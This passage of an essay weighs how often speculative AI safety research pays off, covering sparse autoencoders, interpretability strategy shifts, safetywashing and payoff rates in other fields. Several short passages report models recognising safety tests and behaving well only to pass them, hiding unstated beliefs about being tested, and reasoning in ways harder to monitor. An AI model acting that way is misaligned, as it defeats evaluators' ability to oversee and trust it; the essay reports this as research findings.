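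*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the second explanation. It used artificial data with known features, so the researchers could check which ones the autoencoders found. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data fairly well without finding the right features.

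In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledged "significant tactical errors" in the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations and how many features were active. In its first six months, it learned little about whether the autoencoders could do what it wanted, and it thought it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks.

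In the essay, the team also announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would work on nearer problems instead, check each project against a measurable task and try simple methods first. It wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and was sceptical of long-term bets with no clear milestones. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said the same in an interview, and Wiblin summed it up by saying the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

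#### Uses that remain

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. Google DeepMind credits them with helping researchers extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

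In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the results conflict because the methods that beat autoencoders start from a concept researchers have already chosen, such as harmful intent, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable, but it appeared after most of the failures. DeepMind's team had wrongly predicted that autoencoders would succeed on a known concept.

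Research on the method also continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a project from its fellowship programme on autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation. The February risk report calls sparse autoencoders "widely used", which is therefore a fair description of research practice. They pass level 1 as a way of producing features that people can often interpret, but not as the general solution that justified much of the investment.

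### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team similarly aimed, in the long term, to understand fully how a network works by splitting it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what models are thinking.

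Lindsey attributes the change mostly to growing demand for interpretability. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to notice when it is planning something bad, but models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing so than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Examining activations directly could provide another check. The team also helps investigate what models were "thinking" during real incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked other people's computers.

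The announcement does not mean that Anthropic is giving up on interpretability, which it has already used to test models before release. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour appeared to have dropped to zero. Google DeepMind describes how Lindsey's team found that the model had often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When the researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

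This result was valuable, but it shouldn't be credited to sparse autoencoders. The best method was a steering vector, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts by subtracting the activation for one from the activation for the other.

A newer tool is closer to the original goal of making activations readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The method works like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with independent methods.

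Subhash Kantamneni helped lead both this project and the 2025 study that reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. The skills from that earlier work, and to some extent the idea, carried over into this project.

Like other auditing tools, these could pass level 4 without passing level 2, but only if they work on later, stronger models. The Sonnet 4.5 result is encouraging because it exposed a flaw in a safety test, but nobody knows whether the approach will work on a model that is better at concealing information.

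#### A return to neurons

Other recent research questions whether sparse autoencoders were needed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in an open model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

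In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of an influential early image model. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

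If these researchers are right, sparse autoencoders were partly a solution to a problem that better-designed networks don't have. That would be stronger evidence against the idea than any failed task, and it would mean the field gave up on studying neurons too early. But neurons aren't clearly better in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, a task on which sparse autoencoders also fell short.

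The two neuron papers come from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire. These sources are evidence that opinion is changing, but they don't describe the Anthropic interpretability team's plans.

### Sorting the reasons

The table gives the best available judgement for each programme. Companies rarely publish research budgets, so the resources are only what is publicly known.

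| Programme and start | Known resources | Highest level reached | Main reason it stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, OpenAI, 2018 | A small team and paid debaters | 1, in limited tests | Models too weak, plus an unsolved flaw |
| Iterated amplification, OpenAI, 2018 | A small team | 1, on toy problems | Models too weak |
| Recursive reward modelling, DeepMind, 2018 | Six authors of a research agenda | Possibly 2, through CriticGPT | Absorbed by OpenAI |
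| Superalignment, OpenAI, 2023 | A pledge of 20% of secured computing power, apparently not kept | 1, on some tasks | Leaders and resources left |
| Sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind, by 2024 | Much of one team's year, plus heavy computing | 1, for some uses | The idea fell short of its main aim |
| Full reverse-engineering, Anthropic, 2021 | Not public | 1 in part, with related tools used in audits | Redirected to urgent safety work |

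Only the sparse autoencoder row is mainly about a failed idea, and even there the original ambition failed more than the tool did. Anthropic's change of direction fits the four reasons least well. Absorption comes closest, since the same team now applies its skills to current models, but the decision was probably easier because no one had completely explained any large network.

Several programmes belong in more than one category. Debate had weak models, departing researchers and an unsolved theoretical problem, obfuscation. If OpenAI had kept the whole team, it might still have had to wait for better models, and the obfuscation problem would have remained even with those models.

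The reason a programme stopped affects whether it is worth funding again. One that stopped because models were too weak may be worth restarting, and debate has already worked better with newer models. An idea that failed needs a new argument before anyone funds it again. If a programme ended because it lost its leaders or resources, that mostly shows how much support the company was willing to give. Any long project at a company that sells products risks losing that support.

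Absorbed work raises a different difficulty, because the company that funds it may not be the one that benefits. If weak-to-strong training eventually becomes valuable at Anthropic, OpenAI's early spending will have benefited the field and a competitor. That could count as a success in a payoff rate for the whole field, but not in OpenAI's own.

Some of the stated reasons are also more trustworthy than others. An inventor has a motive to blame weak models, and a researcher who resigned has a motive to blame a lack of computing power. Either explanation may be true, but neither counts against the idea itself. DeepMind's account of sparse autoencoders is more credible because the team was criticising a method it had spent much of a year on. The team published those findings as informal notes because it did not think they were suitable for a paper. If it had been slightly less willing to share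 unfinished work, outsiders might have known about the hundreds of autoencoders it released but not about the experiment that changed its mind.

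## Is useful work counted as safety research after the fact?

A payoff rate depends on which projects count as safety research, and people often decide that after they know how a project turned out. They may relabel useful product work as safety research, which raises the rate. Researchers may redescribe failed safety work as basic science, which also raises it. Or people may come to see successful safety work as ordinary engineering, which lowers it.

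Because successes are rare, relabeling a few projects can change the success rate a lot. Suppose again that 4 of a company's 40 safety projects succeed, a rate of 10%. Counting four successful product projects as safety research raises the rate to 18% (8 of 44). Excluding 12 of the failures as basic science raises it to 14% (4 of 28), and counting those 12 as scientific successes raises it to 40% (16 of 40). If two of the four successes are relabeled as engineering, the rate falls to 5% (2 of 38).

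### Documented cases

The clearest example of other work gaining a safety label is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. It asks questions that a short text doesn't answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. For comparison, it also includes versions that supply the missing information, and these mostly measure reading comprehension. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain in *Safetywashing* that Google DeepMind and other developers still reported scores on these versions as safety results.

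There seems to be no equally clear public case of a company building a product feature and later claiming it as a success of safety research, but broad definitions would make such a claim easy. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) includes among its safety methods classifiers that cope with noisy data and ways of making models work in unfamiliar domains. Engineers want both for ordinary products. That doesn't make the safety label wrong, since a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions can cause accidents, but a definition this broad could cover a great deal of useful work.

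There is also no clear known example of failed safety work later being described as "basic science". Documenting one would require an original statement of a safety goal, evidence that the work missed it, and a later description that leaves the goal out. Sparse autoencoders come closest. Google DeepMind openly reported disappointing tests of them, and other researchers then recast them as a tool for discovery.

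The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was also candid when it moved away from "agent foundations", the attempt to define concepts such as agency mathematically. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) quotes its explanation that it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. We know about these cases because the researchers were open about them, so they are weak evidence that researchers rarely redescribe their work without saying so. Some interpretability researchers also wanted to understand neural networks for their own sake from the start, and for them "basic science" is an accurate description.

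RLHF is a good example of safety work that came to look like engineering. The 2017 paper gave both a safety motive and a practical one, and Delaney and colleagues still describe RLHF as having started as a safety technique. Lambert's March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, presents it as one of the "modern post-training recipes for language models", together with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the effort to put RLHF into production, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, split off into a separate team.

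Something similar happened to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Its creators hoped it would allow realistic experiments on scalable oversight. By July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) was using it as half of its measure of a model's general knowledge.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wanted to distinguish safety from capability without relying on labels. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

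They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

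| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowing everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Avoiding social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
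| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Higher scores always mean safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability.

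The scoring rule can create this link by itself. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated because their confidence matches their accuracy, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

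### Why correlation does not show mislabelling

The study gives good reasons to distrust a developer who trains a larger model and advertises its TruthfulQA score as safety progress. It is much weaker evidence about why researchers worked on truthfulness or what their work achieved.

A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the paper, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may also have put more safety work into them. Suppose a company releases one model a year, each with more computing power and more safety training than the last. Even if only the safety training made the models safer, safety and capability would still be perfectly correlated. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and might not hold for other models.

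Successful safety research could even raise the correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability. Ren and colleagues recommend looking for training methods that make safety improve as models grow. If every developer adopted such a method, larger models would be reliably safer, and safety scores would closely track capability. Someone who then used the correlation to decide what counts as safety research would exclude the method because it had worked.

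The correlations also change over time. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, TruthfulQA appeared less closely tied to scale among weaker models. A researcher who chose the problem then could reasonably have expected it to persist, and how later models perform doesn't change what the researcher was trying to do.

A correlation across models also doesn't measure what a technique adds to any one of them. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 at the same size, so the improvement could not have come from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can separate a technique's effect from that of model size, but they doubt that developers will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

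The correlations are more useful for deciding what to fund. If the next generation of models will be more truthful anyway, research on truthfulness deserves less counterfactual credit. This is the paper's main practical argument, and it holds even if no one mislabelled any work as safety research.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study. Wang and colleagues partially followed it up, using four safety benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability depends on how it is scored.

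The choice of models also mattered. That 0.16 had been 0.85 among the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, so such a large shift is less likely in their results, but all their models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Counting the companies' safety papers

Surveys of published research face the same problem of definition. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included research meant to make AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers and gave each one the category that fitted best:

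| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (small models built to show a problem) | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
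| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

The survey counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at the company. It left out unpublished research and results that companies shared in other forms. It also excluded work on risks from systems already in use and work on unlearning meant to protect people's privacy. It searched the main preprint server by words in titles, so it missed "Melting Pot 2.0", a Google DeepMind project on how AI agents cooperate. The count of zero papers on interacting systems therefore understates the companies' work in that area, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge.

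The largest category includes RLHF and constitutional training, which companies already used, as well as debate, which they did not. Someone who treated "human feedback" as one programme could credit all 31 papers with RLHF's success. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the more practical research in this category because it would bring benefits sooner and more reliably. They thought companies had little incentive to work on model organisms, interacting systems or safety by design, which together accounted for 3 of the 80 papers. The published record therefore leans towards research that is likely to bring benefits, so it is a poor guide to the benefits of speculative work.

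*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an update, but it uses a much broader definition. It counts 383 generative AI papers on "safety and reliability" from January 2020 to March 2025, and adds Meta and Microsoft to the original three companies. Its alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which could describe most work on a chatbot. Because the definition, period and companies all differ, the rise from 80 papers to 383 doesn't show that safety research grew.

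Strauss and colleagues' database also shows how easily a survey can miss an important success. They noticed that it seemed to lack the full InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. It had only an earlier version, with no citations recorded.

A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that safety's share of published work had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because a title rarely shows why a project began, and the companies have different standards for what they post. The author also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started publishing more.

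### Three rules for what counts

Someone counting past projects could go by the aim stated at publication, the team that did the work, or the way people describe it today. These rules give different answers for RLHF, for instruction-following (with InstructGPT as the example) and for factual accuracy:

| Work | Stated aim | Team | Today's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 2017 | Counts, with a practical aim alongside | Counts, since alignment researchers did much of it | Disputed: alignment or standard post-training |
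| InstructGPT, 2022 | Counts as alignment, but not as speculative research | Probably counts, though a separate production team grew out of the work | Counts under Strauss and colleagues' broad definition |
| Factual accuracy | Depends on the paper | Depends on the paper | Split: Strauss and colleagues classed 55% of such papers as safety |

Factual accuracy is hard to classify because it covers two problems. A model is truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match what it believes. Teaching a model more facts makes it more accurate but not more honest. If a model "knows" the right answer but gives a wrong one that the user would like to hear, that is much closer to an alignment failure. Keyword searches for "hallucinations" or "factual error", like the one Strauss and colleagues used, can't distinguish between these problems.

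Classifying work by how it is described today is the worst rule for estimating how often safety research succeeds, because people choose the description after they know the result. Classifying it by the team that did it is easier to check, but Ren and colleagues argue that work by safety teams and famous safety researchers gets the label by default, which they call "safety by association". This rule also excludes outsiders such as Knox and Stone, whose 2009 system anticipated RLHF.

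The stated aim has the advantage that nobody can revise it later. But Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may add a safety motive to please grantmakers. Some aims can also be interpreted very broadly. *What just happened?* argues that "differentially advancing alignment" is hard to separate from goals such as buying time for later alignment work, which leaves room for deception. Under a loose enough reading, a company could describe almost any capabilities project that way.

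A published paper is also rather late evidence of what the researchers were aiming for, because by then they usually know that the method works. A project proposal would be better. RLHF does well on this stricter test, since Christiano wrote about the approach in 2015, two years before the first results.

### Does the motive matter?

A project can count as alignment research under any of these rules and still do nothing for safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano warns against a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He doesn't think improving RLHF is automatically good, and he wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. Suitable projects include training models to answer correctly when people can't judge the result, and fixing cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling its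 users. He would include work on ordinary untruths if they were clearly alignment problems.

People often respond to arguments about labels by saying that motives are irrelevant if the work reduces risk. *Defining alignment research* makes the related claim that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. On this view, what matters is a project's effect on those systems, and a single project can reduce some risks while increasing others.

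The reply is right about value, since a technique that prevents a disaster is just as useful if its inventors only wanted to sell more subscriptions. Christiano's warning is compatible with this, because he too judges research by the problems it solves rather than its name.

But a company deciding what to fund can't see a project's effects yet, so it has to choose by what it can see, such as the project's aims, methods and staff. To judge whether speculative safety research is worth funding, it needs to know what share of past projects with similar aims reduced risk, counting those that reduced none.

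## How often does speculative research pay off in other fields?

Outside AI, several groups of researchers have counted the failures that success stories leave out, and found payoff rates from about 1% to 31%. The range is wide mainly because the groups defined a payoff differently and started counting at different points.

Researchers can choose the projects for such a count decades later, as long as their selection rule ignores the outcome. For example, they could include every grant awarded in 1985, but including only grants that led to a famous drug would select for success.

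### Promising discoveries in medicine

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched six leading science journals from 1979 to 1983 for basic research that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 papers, then checked what had become of each discovery by October 2002, about 20 years later:

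| Stage reached | Discoveries, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for medical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

With so few successes, the true rates are very uncertain. Five successes out of 101 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and one success with a rate of up to about 5%.

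Most of the discoveries never reached a published randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one favourable result. Some of the other 74 had probably failed in animals or in smaller studies, but researchers don't always drop the weaker ideas. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that were later tested in humans had worked about as well in animals as the rest.

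Company involvement was the strongest predictor of progress. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that discoveries moved into human trials about eight times as fast if one of the paper's authors worked in industry, with a plausible range of three to 19 times. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis suggests that companies mostly develop research they joined at the start and rarely pick up work that academics did without them. Companies may also have joined the most promising projects, which would produce the same pattern.

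Discoveries that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later. This gives a rough idea of how long to wait before calling a medical idea a failure.

Even 5% is probably too high an estimate for all laboratory research begun in the hope of medical use. The list includes only projects that had gone well enough to appear in a leading journal, so it leaves out those that failed in the laboratory.

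### Government grants

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, follows research grants from the time they were awarded, before anyone knew the results. It examines 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), almost every grant the agency made from 1980 to 2007, and looks for links to patents. A link is direct if a patent acknowledges the grant, and indirect if a private company's patent cites a paper that came out of the grant.

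| Link | Any patent | Patent on a marketed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.4% of grants | Less than 1% |
| Through a cited paper | 31% | 5% |

Counting only direct patents would have missed most of the influence on industry. The same could happen in alignment research if someone counted only the methods that a team itself put into a product and left out work that other engineers built on.

But 31% is a generous figure. A grant can produce many papers and counts if a patent cites just one of them, and applicants sometimes cite papers for legal reasons without having learned much from them. The method also misses some influence. A grant isn't counted if its research reached a patent only through a later paper, or if its main result was a well-trained scientist.

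Li and colleagues found evidence that is fairly encouraging for speculative work. Company patents cited papers from 35% of grants that targeted a disease and 30% of grants that didn't. The gap was no larger for patents on marketed drugs. Basic research also did about as well as applied research on several other measures.

Basic research isn't necessarily risky, though, and expert reviewers had approved the grants. Some evidence suggests that reviewers avoid risk. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied the European Research Council, which set out to fund "high risk/high gain" projects. Applicants who had published unusually novel work were less likely to win a grant than those who hadn't. If NIH reviewers behave the same way, the payoff rates for their grants come from safer research than alignment teams propose.

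The funder's patience may also matter. Veugelers and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of similar scientists, some funded by the NIH and others by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives seven-year grants and does not demand early results. The charity's scientists had more hits and more flops. That could be because of the longer grants or because the charity picked bolder people.

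### Companies' own research

Alignment teams work inside companies, so corporate science is a more natural comparison than university grants. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) covers about 800,000 scientific papers that employees of American manufacturers published from 1980 to 2015. Patents owned by companies in the sample cited about 70,000 of these papers, or 9%.

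This figure includes citations by other companies, so at most 9% of the papers were cited in the publishing company's own patents. Of the 2,781 companies that published research, 734 (26%) cited at least one of their own papers in a patent.

The 9% has errors in both directions. Arora and colleagues included only companies with at least one patent, which raises the figure by leaving out companies whose research never led to one. The figure also misses some uses of research, because papers from the last few years had little time to collect citations and companies can use a result without patenting anything, as AI developers often do when they change how they train a model.

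Other companies often used the research more than the company that paid for it. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents and 3.9 from their own. A company's research tended to go with a higher market value when its own patents used it and a lower value when competitors' patents did, although the economists don't claim that one caused the other.

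Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center is the famous example of research that paid off for other companies. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com ended up using discoveries it made in the 1970s. Xerox still recovered its investment, at least for a time, through inventions closer to its main business, such as the laser printer. Weak-to-strong training may turn out to be a similar case in alignment. A company should expect research to pay off less often for itself than for the field as a whole.

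### Drugs in clinical trials

Success rates are higher when counting starts at a later stage of development, as drug trials show. In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two data companies published success rates for trials between 2011 and 2020. About 52% of drugs moved on from Phase I, which mainly tests safety. About 29% moved on from Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, and 58% from the large trials of Phase III. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted.

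Multiplying these gives the chance of approval for a drug that enters Phase I:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

For a drug that has reached Phase III, the chance of approval is 0.58 × 0.91, or about 53%. These estimates for a typical drug combine results from different groups of drugs, since the drugs in Phase III in a given year entered Phase I years earlier.

RLHF's odds of paying off depend on the year from which they are measured. By early 2022, OpenAI had shown that RLHF worked on language models and was training on its customers' requests, so it resembled a drug late in Phase III. When Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, it was more like one of the 101 promising papers. A company that pays for speculative research is funding projects at the 2015 stage.

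### Why two studies disagreed about basic research

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to find out where useful technology comes from. They worked backwards from successes and came to opposite conclusions.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes the Defense Department's attempt to trace 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft, back to the research behind them. Teams of specialists looked for knowledge that each one used and its predecessor had not, then traced it to 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it. In one event, scientists at Johns Hopkins University found a way to calculate a satellite's entire orbit from the radio signal it sent during a single pass.

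Research in technology made up 91% of the events. The teams found very little evidence that recent basic research had improved weapons unless someone had directed it at a practical problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study called TRACES in response. It covered civilian inventions such as the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and classified about 70% of the events behind them as "non-mission" research, which had no practical goal.

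Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, so it could go back about 20 years at most. In TRACES, 70% of the events in basic ("non-mission") research happened at least 20 years before the invention, compared with 38% of those in applied research. A 20-year limit would therefore exclude most of the contribution from basic research but less than half of that from applied research.

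Out of 100 TRACES events, 70 would be non-mission. If the other 30 all had the timing of research with a practical goal, a 20-year limit would leave 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%, which is a big drop but still far above Hindsight's result.

The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices. TRACES examined fairly new inventions, while Hindsight examined improvements to existing kinds of weapon. Because the Hindsight teams looked for differences between a weapon and its predecessor, they didn't count any science that both relied on. They also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than a small improvement to a torpedo.

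Hindsight's final report acknowledged much of this, stating that basic research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more and that uses of Newton's laws and similar theories would far outnumber the recent events. It put the typical delay between discovery and use at nine years for basic research directed at a problem, and at 20 years or more for some undirected research. The two studies are compatible if basic research takes longer to become useful.

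Both agencies also reached conclusions that supported their own budgets. Hindsight credited the Defense Department with funding more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance.

Neither study can give a payoff rate. The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology from 1945 to 1963, but the Hindsight teams did not count unsuccessful projects, and they warn in their report that "only successes were studied".

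How far back one looks matters for RLHF too. Someone who traced ChatGPT back six years would find the 2017 paper and give most of the credit to safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, but if they went back 14 years, they would also find Knox and Stone's academic work.

### The Golden Goose Award

The Golden Goose Award has a simpler version of the same problem, because it lists only successes. A group of American scientific and university organisations founded it in 2012 for federally funded research. *2025 Golden Goose Awardees Announced* (Licitra, 2025) describes one of that year's winners. In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, Loretta VanCamp and Thomas Krigas were studying how electricity affects bacteria and noticed that the cells had stopped dividing. The cause turned out to be platinum compounds from the electrodes. This led to cisplatin, a cancer drug approved in 1978 that helped raise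 testicular cancer survival from around 10% to over 90%.

The story is true and the benefit is enormous, but we can't tell from it how many other odd experiments on bacteria led to a drug.

The Golden Goose Award's name plays on the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave from 1975 to 1988 to government spending he thought ridiculous. One went to a study of whether sunfish become more aggressive on tequila or gin. The research projects among Proxmire's 168 awards would make a better sample than the Golden Goose winners because he chose them for sounding silly, usually before anyone could know what they would lead to. Someone could follow them up and calculate the rate at which silly-sounding research pays off, though it would apply only to research that a hostile senator had noticed.

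The Good Science Project, which argues for changes to American science funding, has collected another list of striking cases, in which funders rejected work that later became famous. Katalin Karikó could not get NIH money for early work on the messenger RNA used in Covid vaccines, and NIH reviewers gave Leroy Hood's proposals for an automated DNA sequencer some of their worst scores. The author concedes that these anecdotes may not be representative and proposes comparing them with similar applications from the same period. That comparison would show whether reviewers could have recognised the good ideas or whether most of the rejected applications deserved rejection.

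### Failure rates can be wrong too

People also exaggerate failure. People in business often say that about 80% of new products fail. George Castellion and Stephen Markham argued in 2013 that no good evidence supported this claim and that the rate was about 40% in the studies they trusted. They thought the claim had survived because people kept repeating it and some of them benefited from it. For example, a consultant who sells advice on launching products has a reason to make launches sound risky.

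This kind of mistake is easy to make because a failure rate can be measured from different starting points. Suppose a company considers 100 ideas, launches 20 and succeeds with 12. It has failed with 88% of its ideas but only 40% of its launches. Both figures are correct, but a careless reader could quote the first as if it were the second.

The same caution applies to pessimistic claims about alignment research. AE Studio's concession that the "vast majority of outlier hunches" may fail is not based on a count either, though it sounds sensible.

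### Why the rates differ so much

The counts that began with a full list give these results:

| Source | Unit and starting point | Time allowed | Payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | A published discovery that promised a medical use | About 20 years | Licensed | 5% |
| | | | Used extensively | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | A newly awarded grant | Up to about 25 years | Paper cited by a company's patent | 31% |
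| | | | Paper cited by a patent on a marketed drug | 5% |
| Arora and colleagues | A company's published paper | Up to 35 years | Cited by a patent from any company in the sample | 9% |
| Biotechnology Innovation Organization | A drug entering Phase I | The time needed to finish testing | Approved | 8% |

The payoff rate depends most obviously on how payoff is defined. For the same NIH grants, it is 31% if any patent counts and 5% if the patent has to protect a marketed drug. On the four levels used for alignment research, a favourable trial is close to level 1, because it shows that the method works. Licensing is close to level 2 (use in a shipped system), and extensive use is some evidence for level 3 (commercial value). A patent citation falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2. None of these studies measured anything like level 4, which requires a method to reduce the risk from systems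 that don't exist yet.

Whether we count papers or research programmes can matter just as much. Suppose each paper has a 5% chance of leading to a product, and a programme publishes ten papers whose chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Papers from one programme usually share an idea and so tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the figure back towards 5%. A programme should still do better than a single paper, so any comparison between a rate for programmes and a rate for papers needs to allow for this.

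### Which comparison is closest?

A reference class is the group of projects someone takes a payoff rate from. None here matches company alignment research well, but some are closer than others.

All of these comparisons are too generous because they allow more time than alignment research has had. The 2017 paper on RLHF is nine years old, so most company alignment programmes have had less than half as long as the medical discoveries had. If alignment ideas took as long as medical ones, it would be too early to call even the oldest a failure. But software needs no licence or decade of trials, and Anthropic had constitutional training in a product within months of publishing it. Ten years may therefore be enough to judge an AI method, even if a drug needs 20.

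Another difference is that the medical and corporate counts cover only published papers, while alignment teams drop some projects without publishing anything. The NIH count is better in this respect because it starts with the grant. A company could do something similar by listing every project that received staff or computing power.

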